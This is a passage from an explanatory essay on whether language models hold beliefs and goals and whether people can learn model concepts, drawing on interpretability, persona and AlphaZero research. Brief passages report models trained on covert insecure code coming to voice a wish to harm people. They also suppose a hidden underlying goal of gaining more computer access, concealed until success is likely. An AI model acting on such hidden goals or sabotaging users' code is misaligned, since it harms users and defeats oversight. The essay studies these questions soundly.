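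These processes are compatible with the model having a single belief about the sum, since a person might also estimate the size of an answer and work out its last digit separately. The problem arises when processes disagree and nothing resolves the disagreement. Beckmann and Queloz compare a model to a huge committee whose members vary in expertise and mostly work alone. A committee can contradict itself even if none of its members do, as this example with three processes and majority voting shows.

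| | The shop is open | The shop sells milk | The shop is open and sells milk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Process B | Yes | No | No |
| Process C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

An interpreter could make sense of each process but not of the majority's three answers taken together. Davidson's divided mind is similar, since its parts are coherent but don't fit together. Models don't literally take votes, but the example shows why a model that gives contradictory answers may still contain coherent beliefs.

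The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* reports that Claude uses one mechanism to know that bananas are yellow and another, unconnected mechanism to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, compared the resulting contradictions to those in a book that praises pizza on one page and pasta on another, and said it would be a mistake to ask what the book really thinks, because it's a book.

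The research behind this appears to be *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* by Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), which supports a weaker claim. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether a banana is yellow, and then whether it is red. They expected the model to work out a banana's colour first and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. Instead, some attention heads, which are components that carry information between words, responded when the colour and the fruit matched, and others responded when they didn't.

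The researchers then weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the input to these heads, and the answer changed from "yes" to "no". The same heads helped the model check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23, and again there were no clear signs that the model worked out the sum first.

So there is good evidence that the model can check an answer without first producing it. But Kamath and colleagues didn't show that the two abilities are unconnected, and the checking heads do use features associated with "banana". Anthropic has also cautioned that in its earlier work on tracing these mechanisms, its method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, so a connection missing from the researchers' diagram might still exist in the model.

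Even if the two mechanisms were completely separate, the model could still have a belief about bananas. People can tell that 24 × 4 isn't 1,023,331 without working out the product, and they can recognise a name they couldn't recall. A book doesn't act on its contents, so Batson's comparison works best for a model whose answers don't affect what it does next. It fits a coding agent less well, because an agent that reports a failing test usually goes on to change the code.

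### How inconsistent people are

Inconsistent answers don't show that a model has no beliefs, because people with beliefs give them too. In 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600. When the outcomes were described as lives saved, 72% chose to save 200 people for certain over a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When another group saw the same options described as deaths, only 22% chose the certain one. If the groups were alike, at least half of people would have chosen differently under the other wording. We still assume that these people had beliefs about the disease and wanted to save lives.

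People's beliefs also interfere with their logic. In a 1983 experiment, Jonathan Evans and colleagues found that people accepted valid arguments 89% of the time when the conclusion was believable, but 56% of the time when it wasn't. Beckmann and Queloz describe a similar effect in language models. Researchers found a circuit that handles the logical form of an argument correctly, but other mechanisms that respond to the argument's subject matter can override it.

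Some argue that models differ importantly from people, who can notice a shortcut, override it and look for a few principles that explain many facts. This is a better reason for doubt than inconsistency alone, but the difference is one of degree, since people often fail to do this and models sometimes correct themselves. It also bears more on how far to trust a model than on whether it has any beliefs.

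The kind of inconsistency matters more than the amount. Chalmers would attribute a false belief to a model that gives the same wrong answer however people ask. He suggests that a model whose answer varies makes different judgments at different times, and he compares this to what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing". A human example is someone who says a ladder is safe but won't climb it.

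An interpreter can also ask what the variation depends on. Suppose a model says in half of its answers that a bridge is open and in the other half that it is closed. If it says "open" whenever the question is in English and "closed" whenever the question is in French, she can attribute two context-bound beliefs to it and predict its next answer. If she can't predict the answers from the wording, the context or anything else, she has no basis for attributing either belief. Dennett's test gives different results in these two cases, even though the model contradicts itself equally often in both.

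Predictable answers don't always come from beliefs. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an exchange in which someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model agreed in its reasoning, but then answered that this was incorrect, and immediately took that back and apologised. The cause seems to be a strong tendency to answer "no" to yes-or-no questions about simple arithmetic. Someone who knows about this tendency can predict the first answer without assuming that the model believes 3 + 5 isn't 8. The reasoning and the correction are better evidence of what it believes about the sum.

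### Which system has the beliefs

Marks and colleagues explain this contradiction by separating a language model from a character it plays. A model learns to simulate many kinds of people, fictional characters and machines by learning to predict text. Further training refines one of these personas, the Assistant, which users talk to. Marks and colleagues think it makes sense to attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant, as readers do with characters in a novel, even if it is risky to attribute them to the underlying model.

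In the arithmetic example, they suggest that the model has incompatible ideas about the Assistant: that it knows basic maths, and that it says "no" to questions like this. An actor given contradictory stage directions might give a similarly confusing performance.

The way training on one task affects others is better evidence for the persona account. When researchers trained models to write insecure code without telling the user, the models also began to express a desire to harm people. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the user's request explicitly asked for insecure code. This difference is hard to explain if the models learned only how to write code, but it makes sense if training changes what sort of character the model takes the Assistant to be. Someone who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious, while someone who writes insecure code on request may just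 be helpful.

Internal evidence also supports this. In GPT-4o, a feature that controls much of this harmful behaviour also activates on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. But Marks and colleagues warn that features models reuse from early training may be easier to interpret than features they learn later. If so, researchers could find mostly familiar personas because those are the easiest to detect.

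If the account is right, the principle of humanity should work well for the Assistant's intentions, since the model builds the character largely from human examples. It will work less well for some of the Assistant's mistakes. When a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have made the character wrong on purpose or may not know the right temperature. Likewise, when a chatbot says that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, the error may come from the limits of the underlying model and reveal little about the character.

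Defenders of the account could use this explanation to dismiss almost any counterexample, by attributing whatever doesn't seem human to a limitation of the underlying model. To avoid this, they need separate evidence of the limitation. For example, if the underlying model also got such comparisons wrong when completing a maths textbook, with no Assistant involved, it would be reasonable to attribute the error to the model.

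Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant character is the only source of goals. On one view, the underlying model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. On another, it is like a "shoggoth", a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, that wears the Assistant as a mask and has inscrutable reasons of its own. If the second view is right, an interpreter could describe the Assistant's beliefs and goals perfectly and still fail to predict what the whole system would do.

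It is easy to invent a hidden goal that fits any behaviour. Lewis's interpreter looked for desires that made Karl's actions reasonable, and she could always give a system this one:

U(s) = 1 if s is exactly what the system did, and 0 otherwise

If a system would maximise a utility function whatever it did, that function doesn't explain or predict its behaviour. A real goal would have to affect what the system does across different situations. Suppose the underlying model played a helpful assistant, a villain and a medieval monk, and in every role it steered users toward giving it access to more computers. A goal belonging to the underlying model might explain that pattern, which no single character would.

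The same evidence would begin to show what the goal was. If researchers could predict which outcomes the model would favour but couldn't say what those outcomes had in common, they would still have good reason to think the model had a goal, though an unfamiliar one. If they found no outcome that the model favoured across its roles, they would have less reason to believe in a shoggoth. How much less would depend on which situations they tested, because a model hiding its goals might act on them only when it was likely to succeed.

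## Concepts people cannot express, and how they might learn them

If researchers found a goal in a model but couldn't say what it was, they might need a better description, or none might exist. Pierucci and colleagues show mathematically that some properties of a network's internal states have no finite description. The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't show that any network has a concept people can't express.

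### Counting properties and descriptions

The argument treats a property as a set of states. One set might contain every state in which a model represents Paris. A network with three possible states would have eight properties, because each state can be in the set or out of it, and a network with N states would have 2ᴺ. Most of these sets are random collections of states with nothing in common.

A description is a finite string of symbols in ordinary language, mathematics or computer code. In principle, someone could list all the strings that describe properties, starting with the shortest, as d₁, d₂, d₃, … Suppose the network has infinitely many possible states, as it would if its activations varied continuously. Let z₁, z₂, z₃, … be an endless list of distinct states. The table shows how the two lists might begin.

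| | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ | in | out | in |
| d₂ | in | in | out |
| d₃ | out | out | out |
| New property | out | out | in |

The new property reverses the entries on the diagonal, so it differs from d₁ on z₁, from d₂ on z₂, and from every later description on the matching state. The list contained every description in the language, so none of them picks out this property. The phrase "the reverse of the diagonal" can't be one of those descriptions, because it relies on a full account of what every description in the language picks out, and the language can't contain such an account without contradiction.

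Pierucci and colleagues accept that most of these properties are arbitrary and that no model uses them, so they conclude only that there are more possible distinctions than descriptions.

The same gap exists for almost anything that varies continuously. Some sets of temperatures have no finite description, but nobody thinks a thermometer has alien concepts. If the argument showed that networks have thoughts no one can express, it would show the same about people, provided the states of human brains also vary continuously.

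A real network also can't use properties that lack a finite description. Its weights, the code that runs them, and a direction and threshold in its activations together specify exactly when a given feature is active. Pierucci and colleagues count computer code as description, so by their own standard every distinction a network makes has a finite description. For a model with 2 billion 16-bit weights, this description would take about 32 billion bits, or four gigabytes.

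They acknowledge that real networks store numbers with limited precision, so the number of states is finite and the gap becomes one of description length. But the finite version of the argument doesn't support alien concepts either. An activation of 2,304 16-bit numbers has up to 2³⁶⁸⁶⁴ possible states, and specifying an arbitrary set of them takes one bit per state. The four-gigabyte description is only about 2³⁵ bits long. Almost all possible properties are therefore far too complicated for either the network to use or people to describe.

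The remaining question is how short a usable description can be. Nobody would understand a feature by reading four gigabytes of weights. A description in plain English could also be too long. At 250 words a minute, 100 million words would take about 6,700 hours to read, or more than three years of full-time work, and the reader would have to remember enough of it to apply it. Such a description might be accurate but inadequate for any human purpose. A short description can also be hard to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that compressing a file doesn't generally make it easier to understand.

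### The case for optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that people could understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence within some class of complexity. The weak form claims only that they could understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave any proof to later work, but they hope for a result like one in the theory of computation, that a general-purpose computer can simulate any other given enough time and memory. But a person with enough paper could already work through every multiplication in a network without understanding it. A proof would have to show that there is an explanation people can follow, and the analogy with computers doesn't show that.

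Ayonrinde and Jaburi's account of understanding gives a better reason for optimism. They connect understanding with compression, since an explanation replaces a long list of observations with something shorter that predicts them. A network that does well on new inputs must have picked up some regularities, and regularities allow shorter descriptions. Much of its behaviour therefore probably has a short description, though people might still be unable to follow it. They accept that networks sometimes rely on memorised answers or a collection of faulty shortcuts, which may have no short description.

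The strong form is hard to test until someone defines the class of complexity, because a defender could say that any model nobody understood falls outside it. The weak form needs a way to measure "most". Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest the share of variance explained, but a small share can matter a great deal. In the experiments with the Jacobian lens, swapping a part of a concept that accounted for 6% to 7% of the variance often changed the model's answer. An interpreter could therefore explain 95% of the variance and still miss what determines the model's answer in an important case.

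The weak form also allows for some alien concepts, so it is compatible with Pierucci and colleagues' proposal. Only the strong form comes close to Davidson's rejection of untranslatable ways of thinking. But the strong form depends on what people can learn, whereas Davidson's argument depended on what counts as a language. Experiments in teaching people a model's concepts therefore provide direct evidence about the strong form.

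### Finding a representation before naming it

Researchers can study a representation before they know what it is about. Pierucci and colleagues distinguish designating a representation (specifying which pattern in the model is under study) from interpreting it (saying in human terms what it distinguishes).

Suppose a researcher finds a direction in layer 12 that reappears in many kinds of text. She can give its coordinates and record when it is active. She can also map its geometry, including which other representations are close to it and whether it belongs to a larger shape, like the circle formed by the days of the week. Then she can intervene on it and measure what changes.

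Pierucci and colleagues recommend using one set of data to choose the candidate and the expected effect, and another to test them, because a search through many candidates and effects will turn up some striking coincidences. The effect doesn't have to make sense to people as long as they can measure it. One of their examples is a pattern that makes the first and fifteenth words of an answer more likely to both contain the letter "a".

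All of their unfamiliar representations are hypothetical. In the most vivid case, researchers push a model's activation from "love" towards "Gödel's second incompleteness theorem", a result about what mathematical systems can't prove about their own consistency. Halfway between them is the point

z = ½ z(love) + ½ z(Gödel)

People have no concept for what lies between love and a theorem. A model represents both as lists of numbers, and any two such lists have an average, so the existence of a point between them doesn't show that the model has a concept there. Pierucci and colleagues therefore ask whether the model uses that point in a stable way. The weekday circle is a reason for caution, because Llama doesn't seem to use the points between Monday and Tuesday as times of day.

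People can map something before naming it, as researchers have done with smell. Many people have few words for smells, but researchers have trained a neural network to place molecules on a map where those that smell alike are close together. According to Pierucci and colleagues, the map also predicts neural and behavioural responses in distantly related species. Researchers can use the map without having a word for each region.

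Knowing where a representation is and what it does may be enough to monitor or suppress it, but is less useful for predicting what will happen in a new situation. Someone who knows that a feature tracks requests for refunds can guess how it will respond to a complaint about a broken kettle, but someone who has only a record of its effects in a thousand earlier texts may have no idea. She could train a classifier to predict this, but then she would have a second system to interpret.

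### Near counterparts and borrowed words

Cappelen and Dever suggest two ways to deal with contents that people can't translate. Bridging means finding a human concept that corresponds to the alien one closely enough to be useful. Integration means acquiring the alien concept.

The simplest bridge is similarity. The philosopher Gottlob Frege thought that two people rarely attach exactly the same sense to a name, but can communicate if the senses they attach are similar. A bridge can also capture part of a content, as a description of a painting conveys some of what the painting shows. The phrase "an expectation that turns out wrong" is already a bridge of this kind for the feature Pierucci and colleagues imagine, which covers deceptive promises, deceptive cadences and late branches in programs.

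Two contents can do related jobs even when they aren't similar and neither is part of the other. On one view, "ouch" expresses pain without stating anything that could be true or false, so "I am in pain", which does state something, isn't a translation of it. But a listener who treats one as the other will usually respond sensibly. Cappelen and Dever think that bridges to very alien contents may have to work this way. To build one, an interpreter would need to know what job the content does for the AI system, and human examples may be a poor guide to that.

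If "an expectation that turns out wrong" fits 90% of the texts that activate the feature, that description may be good enough for a rough summary of what a model is doing. It would be a poor basis for a safety guarantee if the other 10% included the dangerous cases.

Integrating an AI system's concept by coining a word for it doesn't teach people what the concept is. People could, for example, introduce the word "gloobish" to mean "has the feature that the AI system picks out when its red light flashes". Cappelen and Dever call this semantic deference, because the reference to the system is part of the word's meaning. They compare it to stipulating that "iliadic" means whatever the opening words of the *Iliad* mean in Greek. Someone who knows no Greek can use the word but learns nothing about the poem. Richardson's borrowed word for the angels' "flurg" has the same limitation.

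People want metasemantic deference, in which "gloobish" means the property itself and the AI system matters only to how the word came to have that meaning. If engineers retrained the system and its light began to flash for something else, "gloobish" would keep its old meaning, and the light would no longer be a reliable sign of the property. Under semantic deference, the word would instead apply to whatever now made the light flash.

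Cappelen and Dever doubt that people can do this just by deciding to. Deferring to someone may involve thinking that they know more about the subject, and an AI system may not know anything in the relevant sense. How hard it is to acquire the concept also depends on what gives the system's outputs their meaning. If the meaning comes from causal interaction with other users, people might acquire the concept by working with the system for a while. If it comes from conventions of honesty and trust, they might not be able to, because the system may be unable to take part in such conventions.

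### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The best evidence that people can acquire a model's concepts comes from chess. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched for new concepts in AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They looked for directions in its activations that separated the lines of play it chose from the ones it rejected, so they didn't have to name a concept in advance.

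They then filtered the directions for concepts that were both teachable and new. To test teachability, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified a concept and checked whether it began to choose the stronger version's moves in new positions. They compared the results with those from training on random positions, since any extra practice might help. To test novelty, they compared the patterns in AlphaZero's games with those in human games.

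Four grandmasters took part in the teaching study. According to Hewitt and colleagues, each had won a world championship title in classical chess, blitz or women's classical chess. The grandmasters tried to solve puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then tried new puzzles. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often after the lesson, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

These results are encouraging but fragile. Each player saw only 36 to 48 puzzles, so the smallest gain may come from a single extra correct answer. If luck alone made each player equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would improve one time in sixteen. All four studied the new concepts, so there was no comparison group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves in random positions instead. The student network did have such a comparison, so the evidence that the concepts can be taught is stronger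 for the network than for the people.

The selection also limits what the study can show about untranslatable concepts. Schut and colleagues kept only the concepts that another network could learn from examples, then taught them to some of the people most likely to understand them. Their success shows that people can learn some unfamiliar concepts, but it provides little evidence about the discarded directions, which may have been noise or concepts that are harder to teach.

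### New words for a model's concepts

People might also learn a language model's concepts by asking it what a word means. Hewitt and colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper that people need new words for models' concepts, even if a long description is always possible. Someone who had to describe a house every time she mentioned one would struggle to talk about houseboats. A new word also discourages researchers from assuming that a model's version of a concept, such as sentiment, matches their own.

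Researchers created a word for what Gemma considers a good answer. They had Gemma write several answers to each request and score them, then trained the word on the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. When they used the word to ask for an "extremely" good answer, the results averaged 3.8 out of 5 on Gemma's own scale, compared with 3.2 when they asked for an "extremely not" good one. A request for a tiramisu recipe produced an effusive recipe with the "extremely" wording and a refusal with the "extremely not" wording. A person who read enough of these answers could begin to learn what Gemma means by "good".

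Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, then tested whether a model can define such words itself. They added each new word to Gemma's vocabulary and trained only the list of numbers that represents it. For one word, each training example was a request ending "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the blank, followed by a one-sentence answer. They then asked Gemma for synonyms and descriptions of the word.

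A model can invent a definition, so the researchers checked each one by putting it back into the prompt in place of the new word. They call this plug-in evaluation. The score is the share of the gap between Gemma's ordinary answers and the training answers that the definition closes:

score = (result with definition − ordinary result) / (training result − ordinary result)

Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers averaged 1.2. Asking for "a statement answer" cut the average to about seven sentences, so the synonym "statement" scored 86%. The table shows the scores for all seven concepts. A score above 100% means the effect was stronger than in the training answers.

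| Concept | New word | Long definition | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentences | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The long definitions work surprisingly well, but a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, helped produce them. Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma twelve questions about each word, and Gemini condensed the replies into a definition. They suspect that for "like", Gemini may have detected how often the word appeared in Gemma's replies. In that case, the definition came partly from Gemma's behaviour, which is also how a person might learn the word.

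A high score doesn't show that a definition means the same thing as the word, either. The definition for wrong answers included instructions for Gemma to reply with random words or strings of characters. That produces wrong answers, but so would a definition with instructions to give plausible falsehoods, which has a different meaning. Researchers would need to compare several effects to tell such definitions apart.

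One of Gemma's synonyms for the single-sentence word was "lack". The researchers thought this was a mistake until they tried it. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's median from 37 to 4. They call such words machine-only synonyms, because they work on models but people see no connection in meaning. People do already understand the idea that "lack" stands for here. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of this research, adds that asking Gemma for a single sentence doesn't produce the same terse tone. The new word may therefore mean a terse tone as well as a short length, and people can understand that too.

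"Lack" also shows that plug-in evaluation tests whether a definition works for the model, not whether it helps a person. To test the latter, researchers could give people the definition and ask them to predict which answers the new word would produce.

People can already name all seven concepts in the table, so the scores don't show that a model could define an unfamiliar one. The researchers did train a word for a stranger kind of answer, one to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% when it saw examples in the prompt instead. People can describe this kind of answer in a sentence, but few could recognise one, so it would be a good test of whether a model's definition can teach people a skill they lack. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* acknowledges that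 nobody has yet worked out when models can describe what they have learned.

### Whether correct use is enough

A grandmaster who starts choosing AlphaZero's moves may have acquired one of its concepts, or she may have learned something simpler, such as to give up pieces more readily for a better position. Since either could raise her score, researchers could test her on positions where the concept and the simpler lesson recommend different moves. They could also include positions that resemble the examples but to which the concept doesn't apply, since someone who relies on a rough cue will tend to use it too often.

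Using a concept also involves more than recognising examples. Someone who has the concept of debt knows that paying a debt ends it, can realise that she mistook a gift for a loan, and can understand "forgiven debt" the first time she hears it. Gemma's new words have a little of this flexibility. The word for a good answer worked with "not", although training never included that combination.

In the position paper, Hewitt and colleagues distinguish referring to a concept from understanding it, and a person who has to ask the AI system about every new case can only refer to it. But if she can judge new cases herself, correct her own mistakes and reason with the concept, it is hard to see what she is missing. She may be unable to define the concept, but most people have the concept of a game without being able to define it.

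People could therefore learn a concept from examples even if no description in their existing vocabulary captured it. They could then name it and teach it to others in the same way. To show that a concept was permanently beyond people, someone would have to show that both definitions and teaching by example fail. A failure with one set of examples wouldn't be enough, because the lesson might just have been bad.

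Explanatory Optimism allows people to use aids, but some aids would make it true too easily. A person with a notebook of examples must still judge each new case, and having the concept consists in making those judgments. If letting a device make them all for her counted as understanding, anyone with a copy of a model would already understand the model.
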